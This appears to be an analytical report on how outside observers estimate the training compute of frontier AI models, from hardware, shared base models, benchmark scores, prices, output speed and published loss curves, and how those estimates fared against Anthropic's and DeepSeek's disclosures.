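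If a developer generates rollouts outside its main training cluster, someone who watched only that cluster could miss much of the reinforcement learning compute. Generation accounts for about 2 of the 8 operations per parameter for each token, so if the developer generates every rollout elsewhere and trains on them all, a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute is outside the cluster. If it trains on only one rollout in ten, the share outside is 77%. Chips that switch between serving customers and generating rollouts also make it harder to separate R&D compute from compute for serving customers, which was one of the better-known divisions in the company's accounts.

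A single site may also train several models in the same months. A site running 100,000 H100s for 120 days at 35% utilisation performs 3.6e26 FLOP. One model could have used all of that, or four models sharing the site equally could have used 9e25 FLOP each. Outside observers who measured the site's compute perfectly would still have a fourfold range for one model, and experiments at the site could make its share smaller still. For the same reason, OpenAI's statement about the size of GPT-6 Astra's training site does not reveal how much compute the model took.

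In Epoch AI's study of OpenAI, the smaller models had some of the widest ranges. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o took between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP to train, and Sora Turbo between 1e24 and 1e26. The smaller models had little effect on the total because GPT-4.5 accounted for most of it. If a company had several models of similar size, the same uncertainty would affect the estimate for each one.

### How to count a shared base model

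Developers often build several releases on one pretrained model. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o. By this account, about 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models came from post-training alone.

If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI had finished GPT-5's pretraining by the spring of 2024, more than a year before releasing the model. Measurements of OpenAI's data centres in the months before the release would have missed the pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's reinforcement learning used 10% to 200% as much compute as pretraining, which would make it 9% to 67% of the total. An outsider who counted only the reinforcement learning could underestimate GPT-5's training compute by a factor of up to 11.

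A developer can also take an old base model and pretrain it further, for example on newer text or more code, which is called continued pretraining. Developers save copies of the parameters during training, known as checkpoints, and can build several products from any one of them, such as a general chatbot, a programming model and a version for a single large customer. Outsiders can't tell from the product names which checkpoint each came from, and a new version number can mean anything from a short round of post-training to a new model.

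In an invented example, a developer pretrains a base model with 1e26 FLOP, adds 1e25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and releases the result as model A. Later it pretrains the base model with another 4e25 FLOP and makes two products from the new checkpoint: model B, with 2e25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and model C, with 5e25. The developer has used 2.2e26 FLOP in total.

| Model | Base counted in full each time | Only training since the previous release | Shared training divided equally |
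|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1e26 | 1.1e26 | 4.3e25 |
| B | 1.6e26 | 6.0e25 | 7.3e25 |
| C | 1.9e26 | 5.0e25 | 1.03e26 |
| Sum | 4.6e26 | 2.2e26 | 2.2e26 |

The choice of method changes model C's figure by a factor of almost four. C took the most compute of the models if the base counts in full each time, and the least if only new training counts. If the shared training is divided equally, later releases lower the figures for earlier ones, which is also a weakness of dividing a teacher model's compute among its students.

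The first column gives the compute it took to train each model. It includes earlier pretraining because Model C contains what it learned in all of its pretraining, whenever that took place. Epoch AI's database and the European Commission's guidelines also count compute this way. Adding up the column doesn't give the company's total, though, because it counts the base run three times and gives more than twice the compute the developer used.

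Epoch AI counted each base model only once in its spending studies. For OpenAI's reasoning models, it added only 1% to 30% of the base model's compute to cover the extra training. Both this rule and the one in its database are reasonable, but someone who compared a spending-study figure for o1 with a database figure for another model would wrongly conclude that o1 had needed hardly any compute.

Outsiders can apply either rule only if they know which models share a base. Suppose they correctly measure the cluster where the developer trained model C in the months before its release, but don't know that the model was built on an older one. They would estimate 5e25 FLOP, about a quarter of the true 1.9e26. If they knew about the base model but not about the continued pretraining, they would estimate 1.5e26, about 20% too low.

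## Can a model's abilities, price or speed reveal its training compute?

Outsiders who can't find out which chips trained a model can still test its abilities, look up its price and measure how fast it writes. All three depend partly on training compute, so estimators have tried to estimate compute from them. Since late 2026 they have also had figures for pretraining loss, which OpenAI and Anthropic used to keep private.

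### Reading compute off benchmark scores

To infer training compute from benchmark scores, Epoch AI starts with models of known compute and their scores on many tests, such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For each test it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, which can take this form:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (log C − m)))

Here C is training compute, log C is its power of ten, m is the value of log C at which the curve passes 50%, and k sets the curve's steepness. To estimate an unknown model's compute, the estimator finds the value of C at which the curve reaches that model's score. Epoch AI does this for many tests and adds anything it knows about the developer's computing resources. It cross-validates the result by leaving out some scores and checking that the curves still give reasonable values.

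Suppose that m is 24.5 and k is 1.5 for one test. A model that scores 50% gets an estimate of 3.2e24 FLOP, and one that scores 52% gets 3.6e24. Near the top of the curve, a two-point difference changes the estimate far more, from 2.9e26 FLOP at 95% to 6.6e26 at 97%. A few badly written questions could shift a score by two points. Estimators therefore need tests that the best models still find hard, but older models, whose compute they know, may score close to zero on those tests, which makes the curve's shape hard to estimate.

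The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from different tests into a single number for each model's ability, much like a chess rating. It also gives each test a difficulty and a slope. A statistical model finds the numbers that best reproduce the actual scores, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes no relationship between training compute and performance, so anyone who wants to turn the index into FLOP still has to fit a curve to models of known compute.

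Any such curve rests on the assumption that all the models turn compute into ability about equally well. If the unknown model's developer needs only a third as much compute to reach the same ability, the estimate will be three times too high. When Epoch AI applied the method to the leading models of 2024, it compared them only with models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more so. Cross-validation can't test this assumption for the unknown model, because it only checks the curves against models already in the data.

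### Why reasoning models break the assumption

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that show how badly the assumption can fail. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responded to OpenAI, which had released the pretraining loss of its own models two weeks earlier. Loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of about 1. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 is at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

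The loss values and capability scores in the table come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's article. The scores use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The last column is a rough calculation that treats the compute of two non-reasoning models as known, using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o and the middle of the hardware range for GPT-4.5.

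| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 3.8e25 FLOP (starting point) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.3e26 FLOP (starting point) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 6e26 FLOP (read off the score) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2e27 FLOP (read off the score) |

GPT-4.5 used six times as much compute as GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. At that rate, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o would have taken about 50 times GPT-4o's compute. But o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built both on GPT-4o's base model. Even if their reinforcement learning had used as much compute as the pretraining, each would have taken about 8e25 FLOP in total. Estimates based on the scores would then have been about eight times too high for o1 and about 26 times too high for o3.

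These factors are only approximate, because the curve rests on just two models and Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o came from benchmark scores. The ranking doesn't depend on them. GPT-4.5 has clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, and the difference comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

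Comparing reasoning models only with each other makes it somewhat easier to infer training compute from abilities, but post-training methods keep improving. Ivanov measured this improvement in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple formula based on the base model's loss and the release date predicted the capability index well. For models with equally good pretraining, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall.

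If 10 points correspond to a sixfold difference in compute, as in the table, 6.9 points correspond to a factor of about 3.5. A curve fitted to last year's reasoning models would therefore overestimate the compute of this year's models by about that factor, before allowing for any improvement in pretraining methods. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. But the best closed models have been improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived.

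A reasoning model's score also depends on how long the tester lets it think, and test settings differ. Anthropic tested Claude models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public settings, according to 机器之心.

### From price to parameters

A model's price gives some indication of its size, because a larger model takes more arithmetic to run. The best indication is the price of input, the text that a customer sends. The model can process all of the input at once, as in pretraining, so the cost depends mainly on the roughly 2 operations per active parameter for each token. The price of output, like the speed of a rollout, depends more on memory, because the chips must fetch both the parameters and the stored results for all the earlier text, called the KV cache.

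The calculation for input is:

active parameters ≈ price per token × (1 − gross margin) × operations per dollar ÷ 2

Vladimir Nesov, the commenter who suspected that Claude Opus 4.8 had a teacher, has estimated price from size instead of size from price. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov argues that most of the serving cost comes from active parameters and the KV cache, so a developer can add inactive parameters quite cheaply. Nesov calculated that a hypothetical 2028 model with 240 trillion total parameters would earn a gross margin of 70% at $14 per million input tokens and $70 per million output tokens, meaning that 70% of the price would be left after the cost of serving the model. Those prices are 1.4 times the $10 and $50 that Anthropic charges for Claude Mythos 5.

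Nesov's reasoning can be run backwards to estimate Mythos 5's size. Assume that Anthropic also earns 70% on Mythos 5, so that a million input tokens cost it $3. Assume that arithmetic accounts for the whole of this cost, and that Anthropic pays the equivalent of $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak. A dollar then buys 7.1e17 operations:

$3 × 7.1e17 ÷ 1 million tokens ≈ 2.1 trillion operations per token

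Dividing by 2 gives about 1 trillion active parameters. To get from there to training compute, an estimator also has to assume how many tokens the model trained on for each active parameter:

training compute = 6 × tokens per parameter × (active parameters)²

The square comes from assuming that a model twice as large also trained on twice as much text. If an estimate of size is off by a factor of two, the resulting estimate of compute is off by a factor of four.

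All of these assumptions are doubtful, and the ratio of tokens to parameters is probably the most doubtful. The classic figure of about 20, known as the Chinchilla ratio after a 2022 DeepMind model, gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers who expect many customers train smaller models on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 405B had 39 tokens per active parameter, DeepSeek-V3 had 400 and GLM-5 had over 700.

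The margin is also hard to guess. SemiAnalysis' *AI value capture* reports that margins on running models rose from under 40% to over 70% within a few months. This table shows how the estimate for Mythos 5 depends on the two assumptions.

| Gross margin | Active parameters | Compute at 40 tokens per parameter | Compute at 400 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 trillion | 2.4e26 FLOP | 2.4e27 FLOP |
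| 40% | 2 trillion | 9.6e26 FLOP | 9.6e27 FLOP |

The highest figure can't be right. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on all its compute in the first half of 2026, which would have bought roughly 5.5e27 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation. That still leaves a tenfold range, and the true answer could be below all four figures. Nesov puts the largest models of 2026 at about 10 trillion parameters in total. If the same proportion were active as in DeepSeek-V3, about 5.5%, Mythos 5 would have 550 billion active parameters, and the lowest figure in the table would fall to about 7e25. (Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP, which doesn't settle the matter for its largest one.)

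Providers can also change a model's price without changing the model. In November 2026, Alibaba's Qwen raised the input price of Qwen3.5-27B by a third and the output price by two-thirds, according to overfeed.news. The model still had 27 billion parameters. Someone who estimated its size from the input price would have concluded that the model had grown by a third and its training compute by nearly 80%.

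### What speed shows

Speed is a separate clue that doesn't depend on what a company charges. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates the time for each stage of serving as the time needed for the arithmetic or for moving the data, whichever is longer. For output, moving the data usually takes longer. In a lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, the head of the chip company MatX, applied the same approach to a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips and looked separately at the time spent on the parameters and on the KV cache.

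Such a rack can read about 576 terabytes per second from memory. If a service writes 60 tokens a second for each user, the rack can read at most 9.6 terabytes in the time it has for each token. At one byte per parameter, a common format for serving models, the model can't have more than about 9.6 trillion parameters if every step reads all of them. The limit is about 1.1 trillion if the service runs on a server with 8 of the same chips, and customers can't see which machine is answering them.

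The real number could be well below the limit, since reading the KV cache also takes time and a company may save money by serving more users at once, which slows each user's output. The number could also be above the limit, because many services use a small model to guess the next few tokens and the large one to check them all in a single pass. If each pass produces two tokens on average, the limit doubles.

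For a sparse model, the limit inferred from speed applies to the total number of parameters, not the active ones that the counting formula needs. A service usually generates tokens for many users at once, and together those tokens may need nearly all of the subnetworks, so the chips have to read most of the model at every step.

Some analysts also try to estimate the number of training tokens from economics. A written summary of the MatX lecture, *Reiner Pope*, assumes that a developer does best by spending about equally on pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving customers, and concludes that frontier models train on roughly 100 trillion to 200 trillion tokens, at 50 to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. Those figures imply about 100 billion active parameters and between 6e25 and 1.2e26 FLOP of pretraining compute. This is a tenth of the size that the price of Mythos 5 suggested, although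 both calculations use reasonable assumptions. The lecture's estimate is for what a sensible developer would do, and a particular model could be far from it.

### What the loss curves add

Loss looks more promising, because it measures pretraining directly and reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's own codebase that was not in their training data. It proposes that developers could base shared safety standards on loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

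METR, an organisation that tests AI models, analysed the numbers two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

If developers' methods stayed the same, an outsider could convert these values into compute. Loss falls by about the same percentage each time compute doubles, until it nears a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. GPT-4.5 used about six times as much compute as GPT-4o and its loss was 3% lower, which again gives a rough calibration. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 16% lower than GPT-4o's. At the same rate, that drop would have taken some 19,000 times GPT-4o's compute, or 7e29 FLOP, which would occupy all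 the AI chips in the world for about three years.

That estimate is far too high, and the calibration may be part of the reason. At the closest ends of Epoch AI's ranges, GPT-4.5 took only about twice as much compute as GPT-4o, which lowers the estimate for Astra to 4e27 FLOP. This is still about four times what 100,000 recent Nvidia chips could perform in 120 days. Much of Astra's improvement probably came from better methods and data.

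An outsider sees only the combined effect of methods and compute. Suppose Astra's loss is what GPT-4o's methods would have reached with 100 times GPT-4o's compute. OpenAI could have reached that loss with 3.8e27 FLOP and the old methods, with 3.8e26 and methods ten times as efficient, or with 3.8e25 and methods a hundred times as efficient. An outsider would need to see smaller training runs that used the new methods to tell which it was, and OpenAI hasn't published any with their compute figures. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan argues algorithmic progress has been so fast that total training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than loss is.

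Progress of this kind distorts estimates from all three methods, but in different directions. An estimator who underrates it will overestimate compute when working from benchmark scores or loss, because the new model needed fewer operations to reach the same result. The same mistake usually makes estimates from price too low. SemiAnalysis reports that newer chips produce so many more tokens per second that each token costs much less, even though the chips cost more. An estimator who misses such a gain in chips or serving software will mistake a large model that is cheap to run for a small one.

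Even the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve could have more than one cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of research and its spare computing capacity in quick succession. If so, compute and methods both jumped within a few months, which makes their effects especially hard to separate. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a sudden acceleration in research, and it fits OpenAI's apparent reuse of GPT-4o's base model.

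Some of the bend may also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Ord also noted that recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code. Ivanov found that this hardly mattered for open-weight models, whose losses on code, web text and other material rose and fell together. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact, and a fall this large would be hard to produce by accident.

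The capability indices show no comparable bend. On 5 December METR hypothesised that this may be because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes. A model can be better at predicting the next token without being equally better at using a long chain of reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, outsiders can't safely infer ability from loss or loss from ability, let alone compute from either.

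### Why the two companies' values don't compare

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own text and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, as Kaplan notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. If the two companies used the same scale, those values would put Claude 1 far ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761.

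A model's loss depends partly on the text used to measure it. Repetitive code is easier to predict than a novel, so it gives a much lower loss. Loss per token also depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. If one developer's system produces 20% fewer tokens from the same page, each token carries more of the text, and an equally good model will have a 25% higher loss per token. This can make losses hard to compare even within one company. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports concern that the published values may not correct for the change.

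Outsiders could solve both problems by testing every model on the same new text and adjusting for differences in tokenization, as Ivanov did with open-weight models. They can't do this with closed models because the test requires the base model's probabilities, and customers get access only to the finished product. Published loss values could also become less trustworthy if governments or developers used them as limits. Kaplan points out that a developer could make its model's loss look worse, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining, without harming the product it sells.

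The loss curves are more useful for identifying which models share a base, a question that hampered estimates based on hardware. The matching values for GPT-4o and o1 support SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI built one on the other, and three Claude Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 probably also share a base. However, equal loss doesn't prove that models share a base. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar values, and two separate training runs can reach the same loss with very different amounts of compute.

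## How have recent estimates fared when facts came out?

Only a developer's own records can show whether an outside estimate was right. Two outside estimates may agree because they rest on the same assumption. When they disagree, outsiders can't tell which is closer. Transformer reported that in 2025 some people thought xAI had completed a training run of 1e27 FLOP, while other estimates put it nearer 1e26. The disagreement shows how unsure outsiders were, and xAI hasn't published a figure that would settle it.

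Outside estimates can be properly tested only when a developer later publishes the figure being estimated. Developers have rarely done this for leading models. The two clearest cases are Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models and the chip-hours DeepSeek published for R1.

### Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models take to train. He said that "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities", took less than 1e26 FLOP. Kaplan gave the same limit that day in his article on pretraining loss, and added that "in many cases they used considerably less". According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would do Anthropic some competitive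 harm, but thought the issue had become too important to keep the figure secret.

The limit includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, who cites a follow-up post by McCandlish. That makes the statement much more informative, because reinforcement learning could otherwise have added an unknown amount of compute. Reports of the statement don't specify whether the total also covers synthetic data or the pretraining of a base model shared by several releases. Leaving out that pretraining could make a model's total several times smaller.

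Anthropic hasn't named the exceptions. In backslashN's thread, Nesov pointed out that the wording would allow Mythos and Fable to have used more than 1e26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less, and Opus 5.0 possibly did too. Anthropic makes smaller models, such as Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so most of its releases could be under 1e26 even if every version of Mythos and Fable was over it. But small models probably didn't push the frontier, so at least some of Anthropic's stronger models must have used less than 1e26.

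Before the statement, Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models initially took about 3e26 FLOP in 8-bit numbers, based partly on what size of model would fit Anthropic's prices. If those models were really below 1e26, the guess was at least three times too high. The number format can't fully explain the gap, because Nesov's guess would still come to 1.5e26 even if Anthropic had counted two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, which isn't the usual practice.

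Nesov revised several assumptions at once. The last row of the table applies the counting formula to them.

| Assumption about Opus 4 models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60% to 70% | About 40% |
| Training hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
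| Training compute | 3.0e26 FLOP | 7.3e25 FLOP |

The table includes utilisation because a smaller model costs less to run. To keep the same price and profit margin, Nesov therefore had to assume that Anthropic's chips work less efficiently.

The revised total agrees with Anthropic's statement because Nesov chose the assumptions to make it agree. Other combinations of assumptions would also agree with it. For example, a model with the original 650 billion active parameters would have taken 7.0e25 FLOP if Anthropic had trained it on 18 trillion tokens. The statement shows that the old estimate was probably too high, but not whether Nesov had misjudged the model's size or the amount of training text.

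Few other published estimates can be compared with the statement. Epoch AI's database has hardly any for the past year's leading models. A comment under the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* suggested that Mythos was plausibly among the first models large enough to use 1e27 FLOP. Its assumptions of 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter do give about 1e27. Nesov's December comment considers 3e26 for Fable 5, a version of the same model. The statement can't be used to check either figure, because Mythos and Fable may be exceptions to Anthropic's limit.

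Estimates based on spending have fared slightly better. Applying other companies' spending patterns to Anthropic's 2025 budget gave 7e25 to 4.6e26 FLOP for its largest model. The statement is compatible with that range, though a sixfold range is easier to match than a single number.

### Could the frontier stay below 1e26?

Kaplan also argued, in 机器之心's paraphrase, that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 1e26 FLOP in any single run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its own research. He said that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms.

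If Fable 5 needed 3e26 FLOP and new methods have since made pretraining about three times as efficient, to use Nesov's figures, matching Fable 5 would now take about 1e26 FLOP. Matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. To keep up, a developer that stayed below 1e26 FLOP would need further efficiency gains every time the frontier advanced, while a rival could combine similar gains with a larger run.

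Kaplan wasn't predicting that developers will stop at 1e26 FLOP. Anthropic itself has postponed pretraining its next frontier model, and Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5e27 FLOP in 16-bit numbers, 15 times the limit Kaplan mentioned. Anthropic's disclosure about past models also led Nesov to cut this forecast fourfold, from 6e27 FLOP in 8-bit numbers.

### DeepSeek's chip-hours for R1

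DeepSeek's disclosure allows a better test, because it gives a measured quantity for one project. When the journal Nature published the company's paper on R1 in September 2025, the supplementary material listed 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 for R1-Zero, R1's forerunner. Training R1 itself took 41,000, and generating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total is 147,000 chip-hours. With the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second and utilisation of 5% to 20%, that gives:

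147,000 × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.05 ≈ 2.6e22 FLOP

147,000 × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.20 ≈ 1.0e23 FLOP

Epoch AI had estimated 6.1e23 FLOP from the number of training steps and two guessed settings. This was 6 to 23 times too high. The chips could have performed only 5.2e23 operations in the time DeepSeek reported, even running at full 16-bit speed without pause. They can work twice as fast in 8-bit numbers, but reaching Epoch AI's figure would still have required 58% utilisation, far above the usual range for reinforcement learning.

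The error is larger if the comparison covers only R1-Zero, whose training steps Epoch AI had used in its estimate. R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours give 1.8e22 to 7.2e22 FLOP, so the estimate was 8 to 34 times too high.

The published settings for R1-Zero suggest that the lower end of the utilisation range is more realistic. DeepSeek trained on about 5.3 million rollouts. With a rough allowance for attention, the rollouts would have averaged about 10,000 tokens each at 5% utilisation and about 30,000, or three-quarters of the maximum length, at 20%. Rollouts started short and grew during training, so an average that close to the maximum is unlikely.

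Epoch AI assumed about a hundred times the actual number of rollouts, with an average length of 4,000 tokens. If the real average was about 10,000, the second mistake partly offset the first, and correcting only the length would have made the estimate less accurate.

Epoch AI's estimate of the cost was closer. It put the reinforcement learning at about $1 million, roughly three times the $294,000 that DeepSeek's 147,000 chip-hours would cost at $2 an hour. At that price, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, and performing 6.1e23 FLOP in that time would require 34% utilisation, which is normal for pretraining but very high for reinforcement learning. The cost estimate was therefore closer partly because the overly high utilisation it implied offset some of the overestimate of compute.

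The mistake raised the estimate of R1's total training compute by only about 17%. DeepSeek used about 3.3e24 FLOP to pretrain the base model, V3. Adding Epoch AI's estimate for reinforcement learning gives 3.9e24, while adding a value from the middle of the range based on DeepSeek's chip-hours gives a little under 3.4e24. For a model whose reinforcement learning took as much compute as its pretraining, a similar twentyfold overestimate of reinforcement learning compute would make the total about ten times too high.

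### Where outsiders came closer

Outsiders' estimates have been much more accurate when developers published the parameter and token counts, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 and Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. Those cases, and recent Chinese models such as GLM-5, test outsiders' arithmetic rather than their ability to guess the counts. Nobody can yet check estimates for xAI's Grok models.

An estimate of OpenAI's total stock of chips did better than either estimate for a single model. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and OpenAI later disclosed that its capacity then drew 0.6 gigawatts. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 0.6 gigawatts is enough for roughly 430,000 of them. Some of the GPUs were probably older chips that use less power, which would bring the total closer to 500,000.

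The disclosure gives only power, so it doesn't directly confirm the number of GPUs. Still, an error of about 20% is much smaller than the errors for R1. Outsiders can count chips in several ways, but they have no evidence of how many rollouts a company uses in a training step.

### Forecasts made from trends

Forecasts are harder to judge, because the developer usually hasn't published the outcome. GPT-5 is a partial exception. Training compute had grown roughly 100-fold with each new GPT model, and Transformer calculated that continuing that trend would have required about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5. Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's total training compute is 5e25 FLOP, a twentieth of that.

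That comparison alone doesn't prove the trend wrong, since OpenAI has confirmed neither number. The hardware gives better evidence. You considers an H100 about three times as good as an A100. GPT-4 reportedly used 25,000 A100s, so a run 100 times as large would need around 800,000 H100s for the same length of time, which is more than OpenAI had. You estimates that even a run of 1e27 would probably have used about half of the company's chips for three months, which OpenAI almost certainly didn't do for GPT-5.

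The trend also depended on product names. A company can call any model GPT-5, whether or not it is the largest one it has trained, and OpenAI had released the larger GPT-4.5 under a different kind of name six months earlier. A forecast of the industry's largest training run would have avoided this problem. You also explained that the old pace couldn't last because a hundredfold increase every two years requires ten times as much computing capacity each year. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, since it requires a little under a fivefold increase each year.

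You's forecast that no new pretraining run would reach 1e27 FLOP before 2027 remains untested. OpenAI had a large enough site for such a run by 2026, since 100,000 recent chips could reach about that total in 120 days. But OpenAI hasn't said how long it trained GPT-6 Astra or how much of the work was pretraining.

Other forecasters predicted how many models would pass legal thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. It estimated each year's largest training run from hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and training time. It then assumed that other models would use smaller amounts in roughly the same pattern as since 2010, with an adjustment for how many came close to the largest. It projected about 10 models if AI progress disappointed and about 80 if investment boomed.

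These numbers are counts of training runs, not product names. R1 and V3 count as one model because DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and several versions of Fable might count as one for the same reason. So Anthropic may have added only one or two models to the total in 2026. Other developers would have to supply nearly all of the models for the total to reach 30.

Epoch AI's median estimate of 30 models above 1e26 FLOP now looks too high. Public evidence places only a few models above that threshold, including xAI's Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and probably GPT-6 Astra. Leading open-weight models such as GLM-5 are far below it. But many closed models have no estimate, and some of Google's could well be above the threshold. Epoch AI's low scenario of 10 seems at least as plausible as its median, but nobody outside the companies can count the models properly.

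Epoch AI's projection assumed that a growing share of notable base models would have compute estimates, and that assumption has fared badly. Of 70 such models from 2023, 44 had estimates. Epoch AI extended the trends in both numbers and got 61 out of 88 for 2025 and 140 out of 155 for 2030. Yet half of the models on Our World in Data's chart still had no estimate in December 2026. The two sets of models aren't identical, but the share with estimates doesn't seem to be rising towards 90%. Epoch AI had treated the missing models as a small source of error, but they are now the main reason nobody can check the forecast.

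Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made a similar forecast for the end of 2028. Their median was 81 models above 1e26, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148, compared with two known models in April 2025. They projected the total compute used for AI and then divided it among models of different sizes. Because they fitted their forecasting model to Epoch AI's data, the similarity between the two forecasts is weak evidence for either.

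Kumar and Manning assumed that 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 would go to training publicly released models. OpenAI spent roughly $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 7%, went to final training runs. If other companies resemble OpenAI, the forecast could be much too high. The data they used also showed signs of a pause in growth, since the largest model of 2024 was GPT-4o at 3.8e25 FLOP, slightly below Gemini Ultra at 5e25 the year before. Both figures are outside estimates, so the apparent pause could be an error.

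### Do the errors lean one way?

The estimate for R1 and the trend projection for GPT-5 were too high, and Nesov's guess for Opus probably was too. McCandlish thinks outsiders overestimate Anthropic's compute in general. Overestimates are to be expected, because estimators often start from the chips a company could have used, which gives an upper limit, and find it hard to allow for better methods that no one has published.

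But some of the known mistakes push estimates down. An outsider who misses an older base model, a second training site or a large amount of reinforcement learning will get a figure that is too low. The mistake would come to light only if a developer's disclosure covered such a model.

Disclosures are a biased sample because companies choose what to publish. A low compute figure makes a developer look efficient, so developers with surprisingly low figures have more reason to publish them. If outsiders' estimates were too high for half of all models and too low for the rest, but developers published only the surprisingly low figures, every estimate that could be checked would turn out to be too high.

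Anthropic also had a policy argument to make. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 1e26 FLOP to identify the models they regulate, and McCandlish argued that this threshold could miss capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 1e25. McCandlish acknowledged that the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes it harder to dismiss the disclosure as self-serving. Still, Anthropic's models may not be representative. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it admits that it can't see their data. If it is right, outsiders who overestimate Claude's training compute could still be about right on models from OpenAI or Google.

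Anthropic's statement gave only an upper limit, so it can show that an estimate was too high but not that it was too low. If an outsider had guessed 1e25 FLOP for a model that took 9e25, the guess would have been consistent with the statement despite being too low by a factor of nine.

Some companies have the opposite incentive, because large numbers can also impress customers and investors. xAI advertised the size of its cluster and the amount of reinforcement learning used to train Grok 4, and OpenAI announced the number of chips at Astra's training site. Neither company gave a total in FLOP, so their announcements can't serve as counterexamples to the two cases in which outsiders guessed too high.

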